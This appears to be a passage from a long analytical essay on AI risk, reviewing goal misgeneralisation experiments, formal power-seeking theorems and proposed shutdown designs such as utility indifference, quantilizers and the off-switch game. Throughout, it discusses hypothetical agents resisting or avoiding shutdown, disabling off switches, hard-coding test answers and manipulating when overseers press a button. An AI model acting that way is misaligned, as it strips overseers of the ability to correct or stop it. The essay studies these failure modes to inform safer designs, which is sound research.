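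The experiment bears on the question of drives because the agent kept pursuing an instrumental goal, collecting keys, after it had stopped being useful. Similarly, animals' appetites evolved because they aided reproduction, but animals follow them even when they don't aid it. If a system did better in all its training tasks by staying in operation, it might come to pursue that in the same way, though the experiment shows this effect of training only for keys.

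To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path $\tau$ through a grid. One was that an agent was heading for some goal, and the other was that a device was following fixed reflexes. They counted a failure as goal misgeneralisation when reward was low and

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

They tried this on paths they had constructed. The method assigned a 0.9999 probability of an agent to paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 to paths that wandered at random. It separates the two failures well on a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

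Their other games show how hard it can be to predict what an agent will learn. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. The agent that ran past coins to the end of the level did not seem to be aiming for the wall there. When the experimenters made the wall passable, it went straight through all 114 times it got there. Yet the component that estimated future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different wrong targets from the same correct reward.

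More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that if training coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent could find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was always in or near one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the reward could appear was quite large. In each case the experimenters knew which features the agent might confuse, and so which ones to vary, whereas developers of a general system would have to guess.

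The game-playing agents were small networks that saw only the pixels of one game. Much larger systems have since shown related failures, including reward hacking by language models from 2025 and 2026 and emergent misalignment after narrow training. But language models, unlike those agents, can understand what people ask of them.

### Whether understanding is enough

The best reply to the whole argument is that a system capable enough to be dangerous would also be capable enough to know what people meant. Loosemore made this case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), before modern language models existed. The title refers to an imagined AI that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore finds this story incoherent because the machine is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet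 it believes that kindness could mean doing something to people violently against their will.

Loosemore blames what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that a machine can't doubt its own conclusions. He argues that any intelligent system would know that its concepts are vague, that its information may be out of date and that its designers make mistakes. If its programmers told it that the plan for the drip was obviously an error, it would have good reason to believe them. Loosemore adds that nobody has ever built a human-level system of the rigid, logical type described in these stories. The only general intelligences he can point to are humans, who weigh many loose constraints at once and don't depend on a single explicit goal.

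The philosopher David Thorstad updates the reply in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He accepts that some errors in objectives will occur and go unnoticed, but denies that people will have to turn their goals into formulas. He draws on an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit badly stated goals. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this goal. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and explained that the purpose of a cure was to reduce suffering. It also rejected collecting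 keys and ignoring chests in a game, because the game gives points only for chests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already given the standard answer to this reply, in a dispute with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that Loosemore recounts. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky answered that people were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the code, sees what the programmer meant and decides to do that instead. A real system just runs the code. It might know what its programmers wanted, but that knowledge would affect its actions only if its design or training made it do so.

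This answer is correct, though limited. Loosemore's doctrine is about beliefs, and the machine with the drip needn't have any false ones. It can agree that its programmers hate the plan and still carry it out, if its plans depend only on a measure of happiness. Many people who decide not to have children understand what natural selection favoured. GPT-4o's answers about cancer and keys likewise show that it can identify the right answer, but Thorstad only asked it questions and did not test how it would play the game after training that had favoured keys.

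Still, Loosemore has a good point about how people design such systems. Yudkowsky considers adding code that checks the programmers' intentions, and warns that a machine might rewire their brains so that they approve of whatever it does. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anyone first. The answer depends on how the check works. Rewiring the programmers is one way to maximise their satisfaction, if that is the machine's goal, but a machine that has to ask before each step and stop when they say no can't rewire them without first asking permission.

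Language models also differ from the machine that Yudkowsky described, because people give them tasks in words. When the shop's owner writes "fix the discounts", the model has to interpret the sentence to have a goal at all, so its understanding supplies part of what a formula would otherwise have to specify. Developers then don't need to specify every task exactly, but they do need to train a general disposition to do what the person giving the instruction means. They train it with human ratings and automatic tests, which are only proxies for whether the model did what the person meant. A model could learn to do what people mean, or only what will look good to them, and its behaviour in training might not reveal which.

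People who rely on a model's understanding of what users mean would have to show that this understanding governs what the model does as well as what it says. The evidence would have to come from tasks where a model has real tools and can score higher by ignoring what the user meant. People on the other side would have to show that the gaps between intended and learned objectives stay large enough to matter as training becomes broader. Thorstad notes that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, and that no known example of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree needed for a catastrophe. But a much smaller gap would be enough to spoil the objective of a narrow task. For example, a coding agent could correctly explain what the shop's owner wanted and still pursue a different objective by hard-coding the answers.

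## Whether the formal results show that most goals favour survival and power

If developers can't be sure which objective a system will learn, it matters what most possible objectives would lead it to do. Bostrom argued informally that a wide range of goals would give an agent reasons to survive and gather resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove something similar, partly in response to people such as LeCun and Zador, who suspected that fears of power-seeking AI came from treating machines like humans. Their proof works by counting options and assumes no instincts or human traits.

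### The theorem

The proof uses Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind Russell's coffee example, and assumes a finite number of states. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that an agent can achieve starting from state $s$.

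Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the optimal value over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

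Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor with three rooms, where it picks one and stays for ever. The reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

For a very patient robot, with $\gamma$ close to 1, only the reward of the end state matters. It should stay on unless the off state has the highest reward of the four end states. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. For a less patient robot, the reward for passing through the corridor matters too, and the probability is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. It falls to 5/8 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and to 1/2 for a robot that looks only one step ahead.

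The theorem doesn't need the rewards to be independent random numbers. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The off state gets the largest reward in only 6 of these, and in those cases the robot does best by shutting down. In the other 18, a patient robot should stay on.

The general proof pairs these arrangements. Swapping the rewards of the off state and the first room turns every arrangement that favours shutdown into one that favours the first room, and no two arrangements become the same one. So at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. The arrangements that favour the second or third room add to the number that favour staying on.

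Turner and colleagues extend this to any environment where the options that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, provided that both sets can be reached only through those actions. For any reward function, the action with more options is then optimal for at least as many permutations as the other action. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, which gives it the fewest possible options. They therefore conclude that agents maximising their average reward over time would tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but don't prove it. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

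### How the answer depends on counting states

The figure of 3/4 depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose there are $k$ end states where the robot is on and $m$ where it is off, and the robot can choose freely among them. If all the rewards come from one distribution, a patient robot should stay on with probability $k/(k+m)$:

| How the modeller describes the end states | On | Off | Probability that staying on is optimal |
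|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms and one off state | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| All three rooms treated as one state, "running" | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three rooms and three ways of being off | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Three rooms and 97 ways of being off | 3 | 97 | 3/100 |

Thorstad bases an objection on cases like the last one. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options outside it, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

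Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then teaching AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy fix. Or they could say that any sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the counting that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

Despite the second reply, defenders can still argue that many goals are about things that a running agent can affect and a switched-off agent can't. A robot that fetches coffee, for example, has a reason to distinguish a delivered cup from a spilt one, but no reason to distinguish one imaginary sheep from another. This claim about what goals are usually like needs separate evidence, because the theorem treats every permutation of the rewards alike.

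### How it depends on drawing goals at random

The figure of 3/4 is the proportion of possible goals for which a robot should stay on. Even if everyone agrees on the states, it is the probability that a particular robot should stay on only if that robot was equally likely to have each of those goals.

Suppose training reliably gives the off state a reward of 0.9, while the rewards for the three rooms are still random. Staying on is then optimal only if at least one room has a reward above 0.9, which has probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. With 100 rooms, the probability is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or more than 99.99%. A preference for shutdown that is usually strong enough to make shutdown optimal in a small environment could therefore be far too weak in a large one, if training left the agent's other preferences random.

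Thorstad doubts that chance has much to do with it. An agent acts on its own values and not on permutations of them, so the permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those other values. His example is his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an intelligent system with some capacity for learning values, if its developers chose its training environments reasonably well.

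The 2019 theorem can't settle this, because its model includes no training and its agents always choose optimally. Later work relaxes both restrictions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showing that "retargetable" decision-makers, whose objectives can vary across a family of goals, also tend to move to states with more options, even if they don't choose optimally. For example, the robot would still stay on in 18 of the 24 arrangements if it always went to the second-best end state, or if it always went to the worst. A robot wired to go to the off state regardless of its rewards wouldn't be retargetable, and we couldn't learn anything about it by counting arrangements. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a dissertation that includes the original theorem, also extends the theory to learned policies. But *The Veto Variable*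 notes that retargetability results still describe tendencies across many goals, not any particular agent.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar come closer to answering Thorstad in their 2023 work. They set aside the goals that an agent's training rules out, and argue formally that an agent that learns one of the remaining goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In the game with keys and chests, valuing keys and valuing chests were both compatible with training, and the difference showed only later. If shutdown never came up during an agent's training, many attitudes to it would be compatible with what the agent had learned. The argument would be weaker if the agent had often practised accepting shutdown, or if the learning process strongly favoured some compatible goals over others.

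### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, the assumption that Thorstad rejects. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. A function $D$ gives each way the world could be a number for how much Sia likes it. On average, no world gets a higher number than any other, and values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it. How much Sia likes one world is also independent of how much she likes the rest.

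Gallow describes worlds in enough detail to include Sia's own choices, so she can care about how she gets a result. If she wants to calculate digits of π, for example, she might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to turn people's atoms into computers. Many earlier formal treatments leave out preferences like this.

In "Instrumental Divergence", J. Dmitri Gallow considers Sia, an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He proves that, for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia's desires are just as likely to favour the first as the second. But in more complicated decisions he finds three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve Sia's current desires, and choices that give her more options later.

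One is towards actions that leave less to chance. If action $A$ leads to world $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, Sia's expected utility for it is $\sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$. When her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of possible values for this sum is proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

The relative spread of an action's value is 1 if its result is certain and 0.5 if it has four equally likely results. Averaging over several worlds pulls an action's value towards the middle, so when there are three or more actions, one with a certain result is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow gives an example in which Sia would choose among three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. It isn't clear that this bias favours survival. Gallow points out that, if Sia is novel and disruptive, protecting her life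 may leave more to chance than ending it.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will choose between two prizes, but can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose the first. Changing them gets her the first prize with changed desires, while keeping them lets her take whichever prize she prefers. If her values for the three possible results come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible of Bostrom's instrumental goals. This bias matters for shutdown because people might want to switch Sia off to change her desires.

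The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose ten prizes appear, one a day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. She should wait on the first day unless she likes the first prize best, so she waits with probability 9/10. The robot avoided the off state for the same reason.

But Gallow argues that keeping choices open isn't the same as staying alive. He imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play roulette, other things being equal.

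The example shows that a bias towards having more choices later can fail to favour survival, though this depends on the safe option ending all of Sia's choices. Outside a game like this, an agent that stays on can usually make more choices later, and one that people have switched off can't make any, so the bias probably favours survival in most decisions about shutdown.

A bias towards survival may still leave survival unlikely. Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to exterminate humanity.

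Gallow's way of measuring the space of desires is also open to objection, because he treats the value of each world as independent. We can't infer anything about Sia's opinion of a world with 1,001 paperclips from her opinion of an otherwise identical world with 1,000. Hardly any set of desires chosen at random this way would amount to wanting paperclips, coffee or correct discounts. If goals usually concern a few features of the world, and especially if they take work to achieve, survival and resources could be useful for many more of them than Gallow's calculations suggest. The same objection applies to Turner and colleagues, since shuffling rewards among states will usually turn an orderly goal into a disorderly one. Neither result is therefore a good estimate of what trained systems will want, though the objection doesn't show that either is false.

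Gallow sets aside two doubts that he considers fair. An intelligent system might not need desires at all, and training it for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. The second doubt matters most for narrow tasks, since it concerns whether it is reasonable to start by assuming that a system's desires are drawn at random.

### Whether useful things are worth pursuing

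The theorems are about which actions are optimal for an agent, while much of the wider argument is about what would be useful to it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the connection by asking what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

A natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to succeed, but we then have to ask what it is more likely than. Suppose Artie is certain to get a job if he does nothing and will lose it if he does anything else. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal. But if we compare every action with doing nothing, then doing nothing can't promote it, because it doesn't make success any more likely than itself. Sharadin therefore recommends comparing particular alternatives. Doing $\varphi$ rather than $\psi$ promotes goal $G$ exactly when

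$$\Pr(G \mid \varphi) > \Pr(G \mid \psi).$$

This weakens alarming claims about resources. Cooking and eating people would promote almost any goal Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison, but that is worrying only if Brett is likely to face that choice. Trying to get extreme amounts of resources also promotes almost any goal better than trying to get none, but an agent will rarely have to choose between those two. If it can choose a moderate amount instead, the extreme amount often doesn't help. Sharadin is as likely to manage to buy a stick of gum with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse with the million.

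Sharadin has a harder time with goals that have no natural end, such as calculating digits of π. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He also distinguishes having vast resources from trying to get them, which is difficult and can fail badly, so an agent might do better by aiming for less.

Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal when it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. An extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which he has gum. This is a poor test for instrumental goals, because finding the key to a locked door helps you open it without making the door any more open. Sharadin notes that supporters of the view usually combine it with one about probability.

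His comparison of alternatives is a better objection to resource-gathering than to self-protection. An agent rarely has to choose between extreme resources and none. But whenever someone tries to shut down an agent that could interfere, it does have to choose between resisting and allowing shutdown. Resisting may promote even a modest goal if the agent hasn't finished its task.

Thorstad divides the argument into three claims, each stronger than the last:

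1. Goal Realization: there are things that would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, which illustrates the first claim, and he hopes to be paid every month, which illustrates the second. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people would seek permanent control over humanity, and most would find it unappealing.

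He argues that Turner and colleagues haven't established the third claim. Avoiding shutdown would help an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity, but that fact doesn't show that agents will want this. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent could seek it in order to help people, save whales or drink green tea.

Thorstad is right about this, but a narrow task can go wrong without causing a catastrophe. If a programming agent disabled its off switch to finish an hour's work, Goal Pursuit would be true of it in one important respect, even if the agent had no goal of controlling anyone. For narrow tasks, Thorstad's doubts about permuted values matter more than his doubts about catastrophe, because they also apply to resistance that falls short of catastrophe.

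### What Tarsney thinks is true

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. He uses decision trees that end in one of a finite set of outcomes. At each point in a tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). In the simplest case, one point gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

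Tarsney also makes fewer assumptions about random agents than Gallow does. Tarsney assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, that no region of possible goals has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The values of different outcomes needn't be independent.

Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position also extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. He adds that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach that position.

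Survival is an example, given what Tarsney calls "a modicum of idealization". A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is open to it. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Suppose the shop's discounts have a 20% chance of being fixed by the owner if the agent is off, and a 90% chance of being fixed if the agent works on them. An agent that wants the discounts fixed does better by staying on, and one that wants them to stay broken loses nothing, since it can sit idle and leave the chance at 20%.

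This argument doesn't depend on counting states, so Dreamland is less of a problem for it. A running agent could also choose to count sheep. But the argument compares being on with being off, when the choice is often between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Resistance can provoke the owner, damage the shop's computer or break a rule that the agent cares about. Tarsney accepts that most, and perhaps all, real choices involve trade-offs like these, so his simplest relations of power will rarely hold between real options.

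He also tries a broader definition, which allows relabelled copies as Turner and colleagues do, but no definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and gives the others a 1/3 chance each. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2 and gives the others a 1/6 chance each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one is certain to get an outcome it likes with the first option, but has only a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which option a random agent will prefer.

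Tarsney thinks predictions based on the usefulness of power work best for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so almost every agent would want it, whatever its goal. If future AI systems instead operate among many competing powers, where seeking more power is dangerous and takes a lot of resources, knowing that power is useful may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

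He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and says that the systems might have values that make them reluctant to seek power. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In his example, several friends order a pizza together, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

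### What this means for narrow tasks

A chess engine can't protect its power supply because no legal move does that, and the theorem leads to the same conclusion. In a model of chess, the states are board positions. Shuffling the rewards among them might produce an engine that plays to lose or to get its queen into the corner, but it can't produce one that plays to stay switched on, because no board position represents being off.

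The engine might still try to keep its options open within the game. Turner and colleagues mention Atari games, where avoiding the character's death helps an agent finish. The states of such a game include the character's death but not somebody unplugging the console, so an agent trained on it may learn to protect its character without learning anything about protecting itself.

The shop's agent is different because its commands can affect the computer it runs on. If it wants only to get the three tests to pass within an hour, it has some reason to prevent a shutdown halfway through, but none once the tests have passed or the hour is over. It also has no use for more computing power than the repair needs, much as Sharadin has no use for a million dollars when he buys gum. We can work all this out from the goal itself, without asking what most goals would favour. (Designers may be able to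 remove the remaining reason to resist, but that is a question about the objective and not about these theorems.)

The theorems matter more if the agent has learned a different goal. It might value passing tests more than repairing the shop, so it could hard-code the answers, but it would still have nothing to do after an hour. Or it might have picked up preferences about what happens to the computer, or the company, long after the job is done. It could then affect many outcomes it cared about, and being off would be only one of them. Counting arguments describe this second agent much better than the first, but they can't show which of the two a given kind of training is more likely to produce.

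## Whether an objective can be bounded so that shutdown does not matter to it

An agent whose only objective is to get three tests to pass within an hour still has a reason to prevent a shutdown until they pass. Several researchers have tried to design objectives that would remove this reason. Nate Soares and three colleagues called this aim corrigibility in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

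Thornley's narrower aim in *The shutdown problem* (2024) is an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the competence requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a machine that does nothing is easy to switch off.

### Deadlines and good-enough targets

The simplest proposal is a time limit. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2022 version by David Dalrymple, in which the agent's utility function covers only a fixed period, so that it prefers to shut down afterwards. A deadline reduces what the agent can gain by resisting shutdown. The coffee robot gained 0.09 of a cup by disabling its switch when its job was a single errand, but about 351 cups when the job lasted a year.

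Before the deadline, though, the agent still does better by staying on. The deadline is also only as reliable as the clock that measures it. If the objective uses the clock on the shop's computer, an agent that can set that clock back can give itself another hour.

A finite target has a similar weakness. The shop's agent can't score more than 1 for passing its tests, but it can always become a little more certain that they passed, like Bostrom's agent that kept counting its 32 paperclips.

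Designers could instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Once it had such a plan, it would have no reason to look for a better one. But it would also have no reason to prefer a harmless plan to a harmful one if both met the threshold, and sometimes only the harmful plan will meet it. The coffee robot has a 90% chance of success if it leaves its off switch alone and a 99% chance if it disables the switch, so it would have to disable the switch.

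### Choosing among ordinary actions

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks a good action at random and doesn't look for the best one. Its designers first need a base distribution $P$, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as that of human programmers asked to fix the same bug. The agent ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the distribution, and samples from that fraction. Leaving aside ties, for which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact rule, the probability that it takes action $x$ is

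$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. So for any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x P(x)\,c(x).$$

Suppose one programmer in 10,000 would disable an off switch while fixing the discounts. An agent that samples from the best tenth of the programmers' repairs will disable the switch at most once in 1,000 jobs, and one that samples from the best hundredth at most once in 100. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would disable it every time if that scored best. Sampling limits the risk without requiring the designers to know in advance which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such sampling to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

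The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many choices. If each of 100 choices carries a 1% risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 63%, compared with about 1% for the human programmers. Designers could avoid this by applying the method to whole plans, but they would then need a base distribution over those plans.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. People have left plenty of examples of common jobs, but there is no ordinary way to do a job that nobody has done before. If a language model guessed at how to do it, the guess would include whatever bad behaviour the model had absorbed. Choosing $q$ is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns about its environment.

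Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation because it would restrict an agent's planning in harmless directions as much as in harmful ones. This restriction is a serious drawback for a company that wants results no human has achieved, but it matters much less to the shop's owner, who would be happy with a repair from the best tenth of human work.

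### A clause against resisting

Boudry's proposed clause sets the agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. He adds in his Human Progress essay that an AI should be indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. How well such a clause works depends on how reliably someone can detect resistance. Let $d$ be the chance of detection. For one errand, the coffee robot's expected reward is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and $0.99(1-d)$ if it resists, so it will leave the switch alone if $d$ is above one in eleven. For the year-long job, the corresponding figures are about 10 cups and $361(1-d)$, so $d$ must be above 97%.

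Scoring an agent zero for resisting shutdown fails to deter it when deterrence is most needed. If the owner is about to shut the agent down before it has finished, it will score zero even if it complies. A large negative score would be a better deterrent, but someone would still have to define resistance. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an agent resists if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user. That distinction depends on complex human preferences, which are hard to put into a formula.

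### Paying the agent for its shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed making shutdown cost the agent nothing, an approach called utility indifference. Let $U_{\text{on}}$ be the agent's score for its work and $U_{\text{off}}$ its score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the agent receives

$$U_{\text{off}} + \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{on}} \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid \text{pressed}].$$

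The last two terms compensate the agent for whatever it expected to lose. The coffee robot would deliver its cup with probability 0.99 if nobody interfered, so on average it gets 0.99 for being switched off. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is $\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0.99 + \tfrac{1}{11}\times 0.99 = 0.99$, the same as if it disabled the switch. If disabling the switch takes any effort, the robot will leave it alone.

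But Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable, and some of these failures are visible in the formula. A robot that doesn't care whether anyone can switch it off will cut the wire to its switch if the wire is in its way. It also won't spend a second repairing a broken switch, or put a switch in a helper program that it writes, so it lacks two of the properties that Soares and colleagues wanted from a corrigible agent.

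The agent may also be able to raise its correction by influencing when people press the button, which researchers call managing the news. Suppose a hasty repair of the discounts works half the time, and the agent sets up an alarm that gets the owner to switch the agent off whenever the repair is about to fail. The repair then always works when nobody presses the button, so the correction gives the agent a full point for every shutdown. The agent scores 1 in every case, while a careful repair that works nine times in ten, with no alarm, would score 0.9. It therefore has a reason to choose the hasty repair with the alarm, even though this means doing worse work and being switched off half the time.

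Other proposals, by Jarryd Martin and colleagues in 2016 and by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson in 2025, give the agent the final goal of being shut down, so that it does useful work in order to be switched off. Omohundro had dismissed such goals as perverse. An agent with this goal wouldn't resist shutdown, but it might find that wrecking the shop's website got it switched off sooner than repairing the discounts. Thorstad leaves out Thornley's ban on causing shutdown because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to switch it off when its actions would lead to catastrophe, but the ban is worth keeping for the shop's owner.

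### An agent that is unsure what people want

In 2017, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues published the off-switch game, a model of Russell's alternative to a machine that treats its objective as fully known. The robot in this model aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

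Suppose the action is worth 2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it expects $0.6\times 2 - 0.4\times 1 = 0.8$. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot expects $0.6\times 2 = 1.2$. The robot therefore has a positive reason to keep its off switch working, because the switch gives it information about its own goal.

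People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6\times 2\,(1-e) - 0.4\,e = 1.2 - 1.6e,$$

which is greater than 0.8 only while $e$ is below a quarter. The limit also depends on how unsure the robot is. A robot that is 95% confident the action is good can expect 1.85 by acting and 1.90 by deferring to a faultless person. It should stop deferring once the person errs more than about 2.6% of the time. So as the robot learns more about what people want, it has less reason to let them overrule it.

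Thorstad relies on the same idea. He argues that a request to shut down is a credible sign that carrying on could be very bad, so an agent that cares about the outcome should change its mind about continuing. (He refers readers to Sven Neth, a philosopher who disputes the result in a 2025 paper called *Off-switching not guaranteed*.)

The payoffs in the game measure what is good for the person, and the robot defers because it is trying to bring that about. An agent that had learned to value passing tests would infer that the owner was unhappy when the owner reached for the switch, but it would learn nothing about whether the tests would pass. The design therefore gives little protection if training produces the wrong goal.

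### What Thornley's theorems rule out

Thornley's 2024 paper explains why so many of these designs run into difficulty. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of getting what it prefers, and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button isn't pressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

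The remaining possibility is an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley shows that this will be rare. Imagine an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that it ranks any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 2 in a long one, a third fact in the long life would make it prefer the long life.

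A further theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. Suppose an agent prefers finding 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow to finding 6 today and 2 tomorrow, and prefers finding 6 and 2 to finding 6 today and being shut down tomorrow. Then it also prefers finding 5 facts each day to finding 6 today and being shut down tomorrow, so it will give up a fact today to avoid the shutdown. But an agent with no patience at all is of little use.

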